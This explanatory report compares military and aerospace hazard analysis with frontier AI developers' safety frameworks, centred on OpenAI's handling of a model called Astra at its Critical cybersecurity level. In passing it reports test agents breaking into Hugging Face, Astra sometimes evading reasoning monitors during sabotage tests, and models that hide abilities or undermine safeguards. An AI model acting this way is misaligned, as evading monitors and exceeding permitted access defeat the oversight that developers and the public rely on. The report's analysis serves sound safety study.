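# Do Frontier AI Developers Analyse Hazards in Advance or Fix Them After Failures?

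## What do "fly-fix-fly" and hazard analysis mean?

Fly-fix-fly means making a system safe by operating it, fixing whatever goes wrong and operating it again. Hazard analysis is a systematic search, before a system operates, for the ways it could cause harm, their causes and the controls that would prevent them. It is part of system safety, a discipline that American military and aerospace engineers developed between the 1940s and the 1960s, when failures of the weapons they were building did too much damage for fly-fix-fly to be acceptable. Companies that develop frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of their day, now present their safety rules and pre-release tests as prevention rather than repair. The terms for checking that claim come mostly from aircraft and missile engineering.

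### From aircraft to missiles

According to *The History of System Safety*, the opening chapter of a system safety textbook, designers before the 1940s dealt with obvious dangers during design and found the rest through experience. They built an aircraft using the best knowledge they had, and pilots flew it until a problem appeared or it crashed. The designers then corrected the problem and sent the aircraft up again. This method worked best with aircraft that flew low and slowly.

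Nancy Leveson, an MIT professor of aeronautics and one of the best-known writers on system safety, describes fly-fix-fly more fully in *White Paper on Approaches to Safety Engineering* (2003). Investigators first reconstruct the causes of an accident. Engineers then act to prevent another accident with the same cause, and in time their measures become part of standards, codes of practice and regulations. The term therefore describes an organised way of learning rather than carelessness. As Leveson grants, this approach reduced repeat accidents with identical causes, but the first accident of each kind still has to happen before engineers can learn from it.

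Between 1952 and 1966, the US Air Force lost 7,715 aircraft, and 8,547 people died in these accidents. The Air Force blamed most of the losses on pilots, but many engineers in the industry thought this explanation was too simple. William Stieglitz had argued in 1946 that safety must be "designed and built into airplanes" just as performance is, and that a manufacturer's safety group should have the same standing as its aerodynamics group. The Air Force Safety Agency's *Air Force System Safety Handbook* (2000) includes an extract from his paper.

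Ballistic missile accidents could not be blamed on pilots. The Atlas and Titan missiles of the 1950s used liquid propellant and often exploded. Nobody on these projects was specifically responsible for safety. Each designer, manager and engineer was supposed to look after it, and problems where one team's work met another's went unnoticed. Within 18 months of the 71 Atlas F missiles entering service, four exploded in their silos during operational tests. In one silo, staff continued a test against the safety engineer's advice, although all the signs were that high oxygen concentrations were about to cause a catastrophe. The fire destroyed the missile. In another accident, a single failure in a hydraulic system brought down a 120-ton door and killed five people.

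The investigators found so many deficiencies that the Air Force judged the repairs too expensive, retired the whole weapon system and hurried its successor, Minuteman, into service. This was arguably worse for fly-fix-fly than the explosions themselves. Nuclear weapons made the case against trial and error stronger still, since even one accident of each kind is unacceptable with a warhead. The textbook calls such systems "first-time safe".

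### How the military made it a requirement

In 1962 the Air Force's ballistic missile division published a safety specification for whole missile systems, and that autumn the Minuteman programme became the first to make system safety a contract deliverable. The Air Force extended the approach to aircraft, space and electronic systems in 1963. In 1966 a Department of Defense directive required a system safety programme on every development or modification contract, and in July 1969 the department issued MIL-STD-882, the military standard that has governed the field since.

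*Update on Revisions to MIL-STD-882* (Smith, 2008) traces how the standard changed. The 1977 revision introduced risk acceptance and called for engineers to estimate a mishap's probability as well as its severity. The 1984 revision was the first to cover software in some detail. The 2000 version dropped the detailed task descriptions and let contractors choose their own methods. Leveson considers the standard of that period watered down and attributes this to an anti-standards culture in the defence industry. A 2012 edition restored the tasks. That edition was still current in October 2024, when *MIL-STD-882E* (DeLuca and Vega, 2024) reported that a Pentagon working group had listed 62 gaps in it and was considering whether to revise or replace it.

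System safety began as a response to failure. The Air Force Safety Agency describes it as a call from engineers to apply the lessons of accident investigations. NASA's safety work concentrated on industrial workers until the Apollo fire killed three astronauts in 1967, after which the agency set up a system safety programme along Air Force lines. An industry that adopts hazard analysis after a disaster is following the usual path, so it should be judged by how it handles the next new system.

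### Hazard, risk and safeguard

A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to a loss, not the loss itself. Leveson's *Safety III* (2020) gives the example of a chemical plant, where people nearby are harmed if chemicals escape and the weather carries them to a place where people are at the time. The designer controls only the escape, so the escape is the hazard to prevent. In the Department of Defense's *System Safety Program Requirements* (1977), fuel in the wrong place is a hazard, but the fuel itself is not.

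Risk combines the severity of a possible mishap with its probability. A safeguard is any measure that makes harm less likely or less severe. The military term is "mitigation measure", which also covers removing the hazard.

A hazard can also exist without a malfunction. Leveson describes a computer-controlled chemical reactor in England whose programmers were told that if a fault occurred anywhere in the plant, the computer should sound an alarm and leave every control as it was. One day the computer received a signal that a gearbox was low on oil, and it did exactly that. It had just added catalyst to the reactor and had only begun to increase the cooling water, so the water stayed at a trickle. The reactor overheated and discharged its contents into the air. Every component had worked as specified, so testing each one separately would have found nothing. Increasing the water before adding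 the catalyst would have prevented the accident.

### The steps of a hazard analysis

Hazard analysis starts by identifying the losses that must not happen. In system safety, these include death, injury, damage to equipment and the environment, and often the failure of a mission.

Next the analysts identify hazards. They begin at the concept stage because, according to an estimate that Leveson cites, 70 to 90 per cent of the design decisions that affect safety are made early in a project. Under the 1977 standard, they examine stores of energy such as fuels and pressure vessels, the interfaces between parts, the operating environment, the procedures for testing, maintenance and emergencies, and the training of the people involved. The search covers the system's whole life, from design to disposal. Under the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), the contractor and the government both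 have access to a log that records every hazard, its risk, the measures chosen and the evidence that those measures work.

The analysts then trace causes, working in either direction. In failure modes and effects analysis, they start with a component and work out what would happen if it stopped behaving as intended. In fault tree analysis, they start with the unwanted event and work back through the combinations of faults that could produce it. Bell Telephone Laboratories developed fault tree analysis for the Air Force in 1962, according to Lewis and Haug's *The System Safety Handbook*. The English reactor shows why analysing component failures alone is not enough. With STPA, a more recent method, analysts look for unsafe control actions and missing feedback across a whole system, including its people.

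With causes in hand, the analysts rate each hazard. In the 2012 standard a catastrophic mishap is one that could cause death, permanent total disability, irreversible and significant environmental damage or a loss of $10 million or more. A critical one could cause permanent partial disability, put at least three people in hospital or cost between $1 million and $10 million. Marginal and negligible mishaps are smaller again. Probability runs from "frequent" down to "improbable", which generally means less than one in a million. The two ratings together give a level of risk:

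| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

A sixth level, "eliminated", is for hazards that engineers have removed altogether. Training and warnings cannot move a hazard into this level. In the table, a potentially catastrophic hazard is always rated at least medium risk while it exists, however unlikely the mishap.

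The grid makes the ratings look more precise than they are. Leveson notes that numbers for likelihood are usually unavailable in the early stages, when the important decisions are made, and argues that informed judgement is good enough for choosing between designs. The 1977 standard allows analysts to use severity alone early on.

Engineers choose controls in a fixed order of preference. They first try to design the hazard out. If they cannot, they change the design to reduce the risk, then add guards and automatic safety devices, then alarms, and rely on procedures and training last. Procedures and training come last because a control that depends on someone reading, remembering and obeying an instruction is the easiest to defeat. For the worst hazards, the Department of Defense's *System Safety Program Requirements* (1993) prohibited using warnings or written cautions as the only protection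 without a specific waiver.

Finally, engineers check that the controls work, and a person with the proper authority accepts the remaining risk. The 2012 standard requires this acceptance before people, equipment or the environment are exposed to the known hazard. For high and serious risks, a representative of the people who will use the system or be exposed to it must also formally agree. Some industries also ask for a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe enough for a stated use.

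The Air Force Safety Agency defines residual risk as the sum of the risk that managers have knowingly accepted and the risk that nobody has identified. It warns against confusing this total with the accepted risk alone.

### One silo, two methods

An elevator with counterweights raised the Atlas F missile from its silo to the surface for launch. According to an Air Force manual that Leveson quotes, the designers had thought about raising a fuelled missile to fire it, but not about an exercise without firing, when the crew would have to lower the missile, still fuelled, to drain it.

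The problem with the counterweights came to light in the first operation with a fuelled missile. The drive held the load on the way down until the last five feet. Then the missile dropped, and the explosion widened the silo from 40 feet across to about 100. Under fly-fix-fly, investigators trace the accident to the counterweights, engineers correct them in the remaining silos, and the exercises resume. The correction may well prevent this particular accident from happening again, but it does nothing about oxygen in the silo or a door that depends on one hydraulic system.

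A hazard analysis of the same elevator might go as follows, with ratings and remedies that are only illustrative. The possible losses are the crew, the missile and the silo. To find hazards, the analysts list everything the elevator will have to do, which is to raise and lower the missile, both fuelled and empty. The designers missed the case of lowering a fuelled missile, but analysts could find it without an accident by asking what the crew does after an exercise. The hazard is a fuelled missile on a descending elevator that the drive cannot hold, and the causes include undersized counterweights and a drive without enough margin. The severity is catastrophic, and the probability is high because every fuelled exercise ends in a descent, so the risk falls in the top band.

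The best remedy would be to drain the missile at the surface, so that no fuelled missile descends. If that is impractical, the engineers can resize the counterweights and the drive. They can also add a brake that grips automatically when the elevator moves too fast, and an alarm that gives people time to leave. A rule telling operators to lower the missile carefully is the least preferred measure and would not be enough alone. Someone with authority then accepts the remaining risk before the first fuelled exercise. The analysts also use the same list of energy sources and operations to examine hazards involving the oxygen and the door.

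Hindsight makes this account look better, because it is easy to list the right hazard after a silo has blown up. Leveson writes that in 40 years she has never met an engineer who believed that people can foresee and prevent everything. A surprise accident is therefore weak evidence that nobody did an analysis. Better evidence is the dated record of which hazards people looked for and what they did about them.

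Proof that the method works is also hard to find. Stieglitz conceded that when an accident does not occur, nobody can show which design feature prevented it. The Air Force handbook compares two Navy fighters with somewhat similar missions. The F-14, whose airframe had a formal system safety programme, had 5.77 accidents from material failure per 100,000 flight hours, against 9.52 for the F-4, which had no such programme. The handbook adds that differences in technology, contractors and operating conditions probably contributed. Individual cases are more persuasive. During a modification of the B-52 bomber, a safety engineer noticed that if a cruise missile's front attachments released and its rear ones did not, parts of the mounting would tear away with the missile and badly damage the wing. The programme corrected the fault before any such accident occurred.

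### Mature industries also learn from accidents

An industry can both analyse hazards in advance and learn from accidents. Makers of commercial aircraft identify hazards first, trace them to components and give each component a reliability target. They also practise what Leveson calls careful fly-fix-fly, changing designs to remove the causes of earlier accidents, as does the nuclear power industry. She judges the approach very effective in both industries because their basic designs change slowly, so past accidents are a good guide to future ones. When aviation introduced computerised flight controls and electronic cockpit displays, accident rates on the new aircraft rose and pilots began to make different kinds of errors. Defence and space engineers could rely on experience much less, because their designs were new each time and the amount of testing they could do was limited.

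Seventeen years later, Leveson wrote that nearly every industry investigates accidents, and that it would be irresponsible not to, but that she knows of none that relies on investigation alone or ranks it above prevention. The military standard also combines the two. Under its 2012 text, mishap reports and user feedback may reveal a new hazard or show that engineers misjudged an old one, and in either case the responsible authority must make a new decision about the risk. A practice is therefore fly-fix-fly when failures are the main source of its list of hazards, not merely because it learns from them.

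A document can be called a hazard analysis and still cover only past failures. In 1999 a Titan IV rocket left a military communications satellite in a useless orbit. The satellite cost $800 million and the launcher $433 million. Leveson recounts that the programme's risk analysis covered only problems that had occurred on previous launches, and that it rated the software constants that helped cause the loss as low risk because they had never caused trouble before.

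### Five tests

Five questions help to tell the two practices apart in a dated record. This report assembled them from the principles above, and no standard contains them as a set.

1. Did anyone name the hazard before the first failure? A general remark that things might go wrong is too vague to count. The description has to be specific enough for a designer to act on, and it has to predate the incident. It also matters who wrote it, since a warning from outsiders shows that the hazard was foreseeable without showing that the developer had looked.

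2. Was the search systematic? A systematic search covers the operations the system will perform, the joins between its parts, the people around it and each phase of its life. The Titan analysis fails here, because it took its hazards from past launches.

3. Did the developer fix the acceptance criterion before seeing the result? A risk acceptance criterion is a limit, set in advance, on how much risk someone will tolerate. The 1993 standard required the government to state the acceptable level of risk in the contractor's statement of work. A limit that moves once the result is in does little more than describe what the developer has already built.

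4. Did the analysis change the design or the schedule? In the Atlas silo with too much oxygen, the safety engineer saw the danger and said so, and the test went ahead. Foresight of that kind passes the first test and protects nobody.

5. Did a later fix cover the whole class of failure? New counterweights deal with one cause of one accident. A safety engineer on the PAVE LOW helicopter did better, and without waiting for a crash. The engineer found that a loss of voltage in a radar circuit would command the aircraft to fly at zero altitude with no warning to the pilot, knew that the RF-4C and A-7D aircraft used the same system, and checked with the people who ran those programmes. All three types stopped flying certain low-level missions until engineers had corrected the fault.

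## What do frontier developers say they do before releasing a model?

Frontier developers publish safety frameworks that describe what they do before releasing a model. These frameworks link a model's dangerous abilities to the safeguards it must have. METR, a research group that tests models for such abilities, introduced the idea in 2023. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR later counted twelve developers that had published a framework. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first in September 2023. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, followed that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. Each company writes its own framework and can change it.

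### From threat model to decision

A model goes through much the same steps in each framework. OpenAI's cybersecurity rules are a good example, because in September 2026 the company released a model that had reached the highest level those rules define.

Developers say they start with a threat model, an account of how a model's abilities could lead to severe harm. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. In cybersecurity, OpenAI's main worry is that attackers could use a model to automate existing kinds of attack and launch many more of them. OpenAI also warns that a model that can act alone for long periods might bypass the company's monitoring and its sandboxes, the isolated environments in which models run, which would leave OpenAI unable to track any other risk.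 It published this warning in April 2025, 15 months before agents in one of its own cybersecurity tests broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

OpenAI derives capability thresholds from the threat model, describing what a model would need to be able to do for the risk to rise. A model reaches the High threshold in cybersecurity if it removes the bottlenecks that limit the scale of attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets or the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities. It reaches the Critical threshold if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets when given only a broad goal.

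Dangerous-capability evaluations then test whether the model has reached a threshold. Testers try to get as much out of the model as a determined attacker could, using its strongest settings, the best supporting software available and a version that almost never refuses on safety grounds. Automated tests come first, and OpenAI decides in advance what score on each would suggest that the model has reached the threshold. Slower studies by human experts or outside laboratories can follow. OpenAI treats any single result as a lower bound on the model's capability, because people keep finding ways to get more out of a model after its release.

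The safeguards OpenAI requires depend on which threshold a model reaches. For a model that reaches the High threshold in cybersecurity, it requires tight security around the model, protection against misuse before external release, and protection against the model's own misbehaviour before large-scale internal use. For a Critical model, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

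Staff then write two reports, one on the model's capabilities and one on its safeguards and the risk that remains. They send both to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel of OpenAI leaders, which can recommend release, ask for more evidence or find the safeguards inadequate. The chief executive, or someone they designate, makes the decision and accepts the remaining risk. Company leaders appoint the panel's members and can decide without the panel, although the board can reverse the decision.

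Unlike the 2012 military standard, OpenAI's framework does not require anyone to agree to the risk on behalf of the people exposed to it. However, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, METR and three other organisations began to assess the company's alignment work, safeguards and monitoring from inside in November 2026.

### A model at the Critical level

In February 2026, OpenAI released the first model that it treated as High in cybersecurity, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached the next threshold, Critical. OpenAI had come to that conclusion the night before.

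By 1 September OpenAI was sure. Astra had scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known vulnerabilities into working attacks. Astra might have seen some of that material in training, so OpenAI built another version of the test from 20 serious and more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In sessions led by experts, it broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the computer running it. It also gained full control of a hardened operating system, starting from an ordinary user account.

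The safeguards are harder to check against a rule, because the April 2025 framework sets no safeguard standard for the Critical level. OpenAI wrote there that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would revise the framework. Two weeks later, it declared Astra Critical under the existing definition. It set out the protections a Critical model needs in the same post in which it judged Astra's sufficient.

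In the meantime, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which models learn from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models. It also kept a large training run on hold until 28 August and stopped any work on Astra that did not yet meet new security requirements. Other work on Astra continued. Whether this satisfies the instruction to halt depends on whether the August security requirements count as a Critical standard.

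OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September and at first limited its most advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers. In tests that used tricks to extract forbidden help with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for its predecessor. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also disclosed that when testers asked Astra to carry out sabotage, it could sometimes evade the monitors that read its written reasoning for signs of trouble. OpenAI knew this before the release but judged that the safeguards as a whole were enough, a decision that a system safety engineer would call accepting a residual risk.

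### How the three frameworks differ

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also link thresholds to safeguards, but bind their companies differently.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | 2 (April 2025) | 3.4 (July 2026) | 3.1 (April 2026) |
| Risks with thresholds | Biological and chemical weapons; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | Chemical and biological weapons; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; AI research and misalignment |
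| What a threshold triggers | Required safeguards, before release at High and during development at Critical | Anthropic's own plans, with separate recommendations for the whole industry | Safeguards and a review of the remaining risk, plus a safety case at critical levels |
| Who decides | Chief executive or a delegate | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | An unnamed "appropriate governance function" |

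Anthropic's policy differs most from the others. Since February 2026 it has separated the company's own plans from its recommendations for all developers, and Anthropic does not commit to following those recommendations if other developers don't. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. It does promise to delay a model capable of automating AI research in certain cases, such as when it has a clear lead but cannot yet make a strong argument that the model is safe, or when all its competitors have strong safety measures and its own are not as good.

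Anthropic also works to a different timetable, publishing a Risk Report on its models every three to six months and adding a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model. The July 2026 version of its policy has no separate threshold for cybersecurity, the area in which OpenAI's rules were tested hardest.

Google DeepMind also sets "alert thresholds" meant to give warning before a model can reach a critical level between two rounds of testing. An alert leads to a response plan, usually to add safeguards. If the model turns out to be far from the critical level, the plan can instead be to move the threshold. In April 2026 the company introduced lower levels for risks that are significant but not severe. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review, calls this an improvement but describes the new governance section as thin and the process as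 still reliant on internal judgement.

In its 2025 framework, Meta worked backwards from catastrophic outcomes to the scenarios that could produce them. xAI, the developer of Grok, relied more on benchmark scores in its framework that year and set numerical limits on how often a model could answer dangerous questions.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind describe the dangers of future models in advance but settle many of the safeguards when the model arrives. All three admit that they have not yet worked out the hardest ones. OpenAI has put off writing its Critical standard. Anthropic found that listing specific controls for future models was "overly rigid", so it asks developers for a strong argument that a model is safe. Google DeepMind writes that it cannot always anticipate which measures will suit models beyond the current frontier and may choose them once a model reaches the relevant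 capability level.

The three developers also let competitors' conduct affect how much risk they accept. OpenAI can relax its requirements if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It must announce the change publicly, remain more protective than that developer and judge that the change does not meaningfully raise the overall risk. Google DeepMind can treat a rival model's weak protections as a reason to think its own release adds little danger. Anthropic's board and an oversight trust must approve any Risk Report that relies heavily on this kind of argument. The developers' risk acceptance criteria are therefore only partly fixed in advance, and can change when another company releases a model.

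### Which risks OpenAI tracks

OpenAI tests for a capability in every major release if the risk it creates meets all five of these criteria:

1. Plausible: it is possible to identify a causal path from the capability to severe harm.
2. Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely follow the potential for that harm.
3. Severe: there is a plausible threat model in which the capability leads to harm above the bar of thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars.
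4. Net new: nobody could bring about the same outcome, at that scale or cost or with so little skill, using the tools of about 2021 and no frontier AI.
5. Instantaneous or irremediable: the harm is felt immediately, or it is inevitable because no feasible remedy exists.

Biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement meet OpenAI's criteria for tracking. OpenAI studies five other areas as "Research Categories" and may track them later. These include nuclear weapons and models that hide their abilities during tests or undermine their own safeguards.

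The fifth criterion separates harms that a company can correct after release from those it must prevent. Missile engineers made a similar distinction when they decided that a warhead had to be safe the first time. OpenAI's criteria exclude harm that builds up slowly and can still be corrected, even if it affects a great many people. They also exclude any harm below the severity threshold, such as a chatbot's effect on one vulnerable user. OpenAI tests for some of these harms before release, but under other safety policies.

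Persuasion is the clearest example of a risk handled mostly after release. OpenAI removed it from its safety framework in April 2025, and *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported that the company no longer considered mass manipulation and disinformation a critical risk. OpenAI now relies on rules for how its models should behave, a ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of influence operations. The rules and the ban apply from the day of release, but investigations can begin only once people are using the product.

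OpenAI's explanation is that many of the problems need solutions from society as a whole and that persuasion does not fit the criteria, but it does not say which criterion persuasion fails. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, an essay on the discussion forum LessWrong, objects that the purpose of such a framework is to make developers track risks long before they become problems. Google DeepMind, by contrast, has a threshold for models that can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, although it calls the threshold exploratory.

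### Claims of foresight and claims of learning

Developers usually present their frameworks as ways to prepare for risks in advance. Google DeepMind promises "proactive mitigation plans", and Flynn, King and Dragan (2025), announcing the third version of its framework, wrote of "staying ahead of emerging risks". When Astra approached the Critical level, OpenAI pointed out that it had first published its framework well before models had such abilities, to guide what it would do when they arrived.

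The same companies also say that they learn by releasing models. In the introduction to its first framework, OpenAI (2023) wrote that "practical experience with iterative deployment" had enabled it to "proactively improve" its safety infrastructure. Iterative deployment means releasing models in stages and using what happens to improve the models and their safeguards. Google DeepMind may revise its safety cases after release based on monitoring and incidents. Anthropic expects to keep changing its policy as it learns more about capabilities and risks.

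These claims are compatible if each applies to a different kind of risk. OpenAI makes roughly this distinction in a footnote to its 2025 framework. Past deployments are an important source of information about existing risks, it says, but new kinds of severe harm may require significant safeguards even though they have never happened. The missile engineers made a similar argument against fly-fix-fly.

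With Astra, OpenAI acted on both an incident and a forecast. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the company introduced strict controls on training and testing after the Hugging Face break-in, to deal with vulnerabilities the incident had exposed. Soon afterwards, the company concluded that Astra might be Critical and strengthened the controls again. The monitoring it added to the public release came from a system it had developed for internal use. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI stressed that its new measures were not simply a reaction to the incident. The system card supports this for the second round of controls but not for the first.

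OpenAI's later account of its practice puts less weight on the moment of release. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published in November 2026, describes layers of protection that begin during research, when models are contained in sandboxes. OpenAI says it then tests models for alignment and monitors them closely during internal deployment, and applies further safeguards against misuse and misbehaviour once the public has access.

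### What the law requires

Safety frameworks began as voluntary documents, but governments now require some of their contents. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework. They must explain in it how they use thresholds to assess whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, and how they review that assessment before deploying the model or using it extensively inside the company. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will also require developers to publish frameworks and to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours.

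The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI contains commitments that are closer to a hazard analysis. Developers can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories agree to search for systemic risks through a structured process, develop scenarios for each risk and decide in advance how much risk they will accept. They must cover four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over a model; and harmful manipulation.

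OpenAI responded to the Californian and European rules in May 2026 with its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which does not mention the New York law. OpenAI (2026) said at the time that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. The new document has a much lower threshold for harm, covering risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

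For cyberattacks, the document has three tiers of capability, and the upper two repeat the High and Critical thresholds almost word for word. If the remaining risk exceeds an acceptable level, OpenAI will not deploy the model without further safeguards. It must also record why it considers a risk acceptable and the foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning might fail. Engineers would recognise this as good practice. But the document gives no figure for an acceptable level of risk, and OpenAI decides by what it calls a "holistic judgment" of the evidence.

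The document is weakest on harmful manipulation. OpenAI includes it among the four risks, as the European code requires, but sets no tiers for it and calls its approach exploratory. It argues that measures such as monitoring after deployment address many of these risks better than testing beforehand. OpenAI has therefore identified manipulation in advance but expects to control much of it only after release.

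## Do capability thresholds and dangerous-capability tests amount to a hazard analysis?

Capability thresholds and dangerous-capability tests cover part of a hazard analysis. Developers name some catastrophic harms in advance, test models for the abilities that could cause them, and decide who accepts the remaining risk. Their published frameworks contain much less about how they look for hazards, how likely they think the harms are, or how the people and software around a model might let it do damage.

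Capability thresholds and dangerous-capability tests do part of a hazard analysis, and they do it in advance. When METR first compared safety policies in August 2024, every policy it studied used capability thresholds for dangers such as help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that copy themselves. Developers named these dangers before anyone had caused a biological or cyber catastrophe with an AI model. Some of their threat models are specific enough for a designer to act on, such as OpenAI's description of High capability in cybersecurity.

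### The steps side by side

The frameworks cover the beginning and end of a hazard analysis better than the middle.

| Step in a hazard analysis | What the frameworks contain | Extent |
|---|---|---|
| Name the losses to prevent | Mass casualties and very large economic damage | Present, for catastrophes |
| Define the system and its uses | The model's abilities, with little on users, tools and permissions | Mostly absent |
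| Search for hazards | Threat models in a few fixed areas | Partial |
| Trace causes | Routes from misuse to harm, with little on how the developer's own controls could fail | Partial |
| Rate severity and probability | A bar for severity, with capability standing in for probability | Partial |
| Set a risk acceptance criterion | Capability thresholds, written in advance but open to revision | Partial |
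| Choose controls, starting with design | Mostly guards around an ability the model already has | Partial |
| Check the controls | Tests of safeguards and attempts to defeat them | Present, with a short track record |
| Accept the remaining risk | A decision by senior executives or an internal body | Present, but internal |

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent. The median for identifying risks was 16 per cent, and most companies scored close to zero on looking for risks that nobody had yet identified, because their frameworks start from fixed categories. Like the Titan IV analysts, AI developers searched for dangers only within a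 list set beforehand, although only the analysts took their list from past accidents.

These scores measure what companies promise in writing. A company may do more or less than it publishes, and the scoring involves judgement. The scores also predate the 2026 versions of the frameworks. A company that adopted the best practice of each of its peers would have scored 54 per cent. Much of the shortfall is therefore not due to missing methods. The exception may be risk analysis, where the best practices together reach only 39 per cent. Stelling and colleagues suggest that some of the necessary techniques do not exist yet.

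AI practice differs most from older industries in its acceptance criteria. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and one below one in a million is broadly acceptable. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026), an Oxford-hosted review, contrasts these figures with capability thresholds, which use an ability as a proxy for risk. OpenAI's criterion of thousands of casualties specifies how severe an outcome must be, but not how improbable OpenAI must make it.

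Without such a limit, it is hard to tell how strong a safeguard needs to be. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests for forbidden help with cyberattacks, but there is no tolerable failure rate to compare this with. The safety engineers McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) make a similar point about earlier models in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*. They are used to targets of at most one unsafe failure per million operations, whereas developers reported that attackers got past safeguards tens of per cent of the time. The engineers add that even this rate might be acceptable in some uses, but that the frameworks mostly leave out how a model will be used.

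In a hazard analysis, an engineer should be able to trace any limit back to the loss it is there to prevent. For the companies' capability thresholds, the reasoning from harm to threshold is often missing. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) describes the thresholds as ad hoc, with limited justification. This is a bigger problem than a lack of probabilities, since system safety engineers often work without probabilities early in a project and would not reject an analysis merely for lacking them.

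Developers also measure risk against different baselines. Comparing a new system with an existing one is a legitimate method, and European transport regulators require new systems to be at least as safe as the current state of the art. But if the baseline is another AI model, every release can look acceptable because it adds only a little danger to what rivals already offer, even as the total keeps rising. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) warns that this can gradually normalise intolerable risks. OpenAI partly avoids the problem when it selects risks to track, because it uses the tools of about 2021 as its baseline. Google DeepMind's allowance for rivals' weak protections has no such fixed baseline.

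Ziosi and colleagues also find that developers often leave out a safety margin, although the European code requires one. A margin would allow for tests that fail to draw out a model's full ability, safeguards that attackers get around, and improvements after the assessment. OpenAI partly addresses this by treating its test results as lower bounds, and Google DeepMind does so with its alert thresholds.

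Engineers would rather remove a hazard than guard against it, but this order of controls is technically difficult to follow with language models. The nearest equivalent to removing the hazard is keeping dangerous material out of the training data. According to the research that Ziosi and colleagues review, this may work for complex knowledge in science and engineering, but not for simpler tendencies such as toxic language. Developers can also try to make a trained model "unlearn" an ability, but attackers can often bring it back. So developers rely heavily on guards such as refusal training, classifiers and monitors.

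### A capability is not a hazard

Safety engineers' main criticism is that the thresholds describe the capabilities of a model, while a hazard is a state of a whole system. That system includes the model's users and operators, the tools it can call and the infrastructure it runs on.

A model that can break into well-defended networks has little opportunity to cause a loss while it runs on an isolated machine with sound containment. Giving it a network connection and passwords creates a hazard, although the model has not changed. A much weaker model can also be part of a hazard if it has permission to alter a company's live systems and nobody checks its work. A capability threshold would pick out the strong model in both settings and miss the weak one.

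McDermid and colleagues at the University of York concluded that Google DeepMind's early capability levels "are not hazards or failure modes". They compare the levels to what aircraft engineers call particular risks, such as an engine bursting in flight and cutting fuel lines, hydraulics and power at once. They argue that nobody can assess the risk of a capability without considering where it is used. For example, a humanoid robot in a care home works close to frail people who may move unpredictably, so its designers limit the force it can apply. In a factory, the people in danger are probably maintenance staff, and the most important control may be a way to switch off the robot's autonomy before they start work.

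Developers can reasonably reply that a general-purpose model has no fixed use to analyse. McDermid and colleagues know this difficulty from their own field. One of them advised on an electric car motor that manufacturers could fit to every wheel, to the rear wheels only or to an axle, and analysing all the possible arrangements was harder than analysing one actual car. A language model has far more possible uses than the motor had arrangements. Testing for capability is therefore a sensible shortcut, because a model that cannot help to design a pathogen in any setting will not do so in a setting that nobody thought of.

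The shortcut stops working once the model has the ability. OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached this point in cybersecurity. From then on, safety depends on classifiers, monitors, access rules and the staff who respond to alarms. A test of the model's abilities does not measure these parts of the surrounding system. Developers do test some safeguards separately, but testing components one at a time would not have revealed the fault in Leveson's English reactor.

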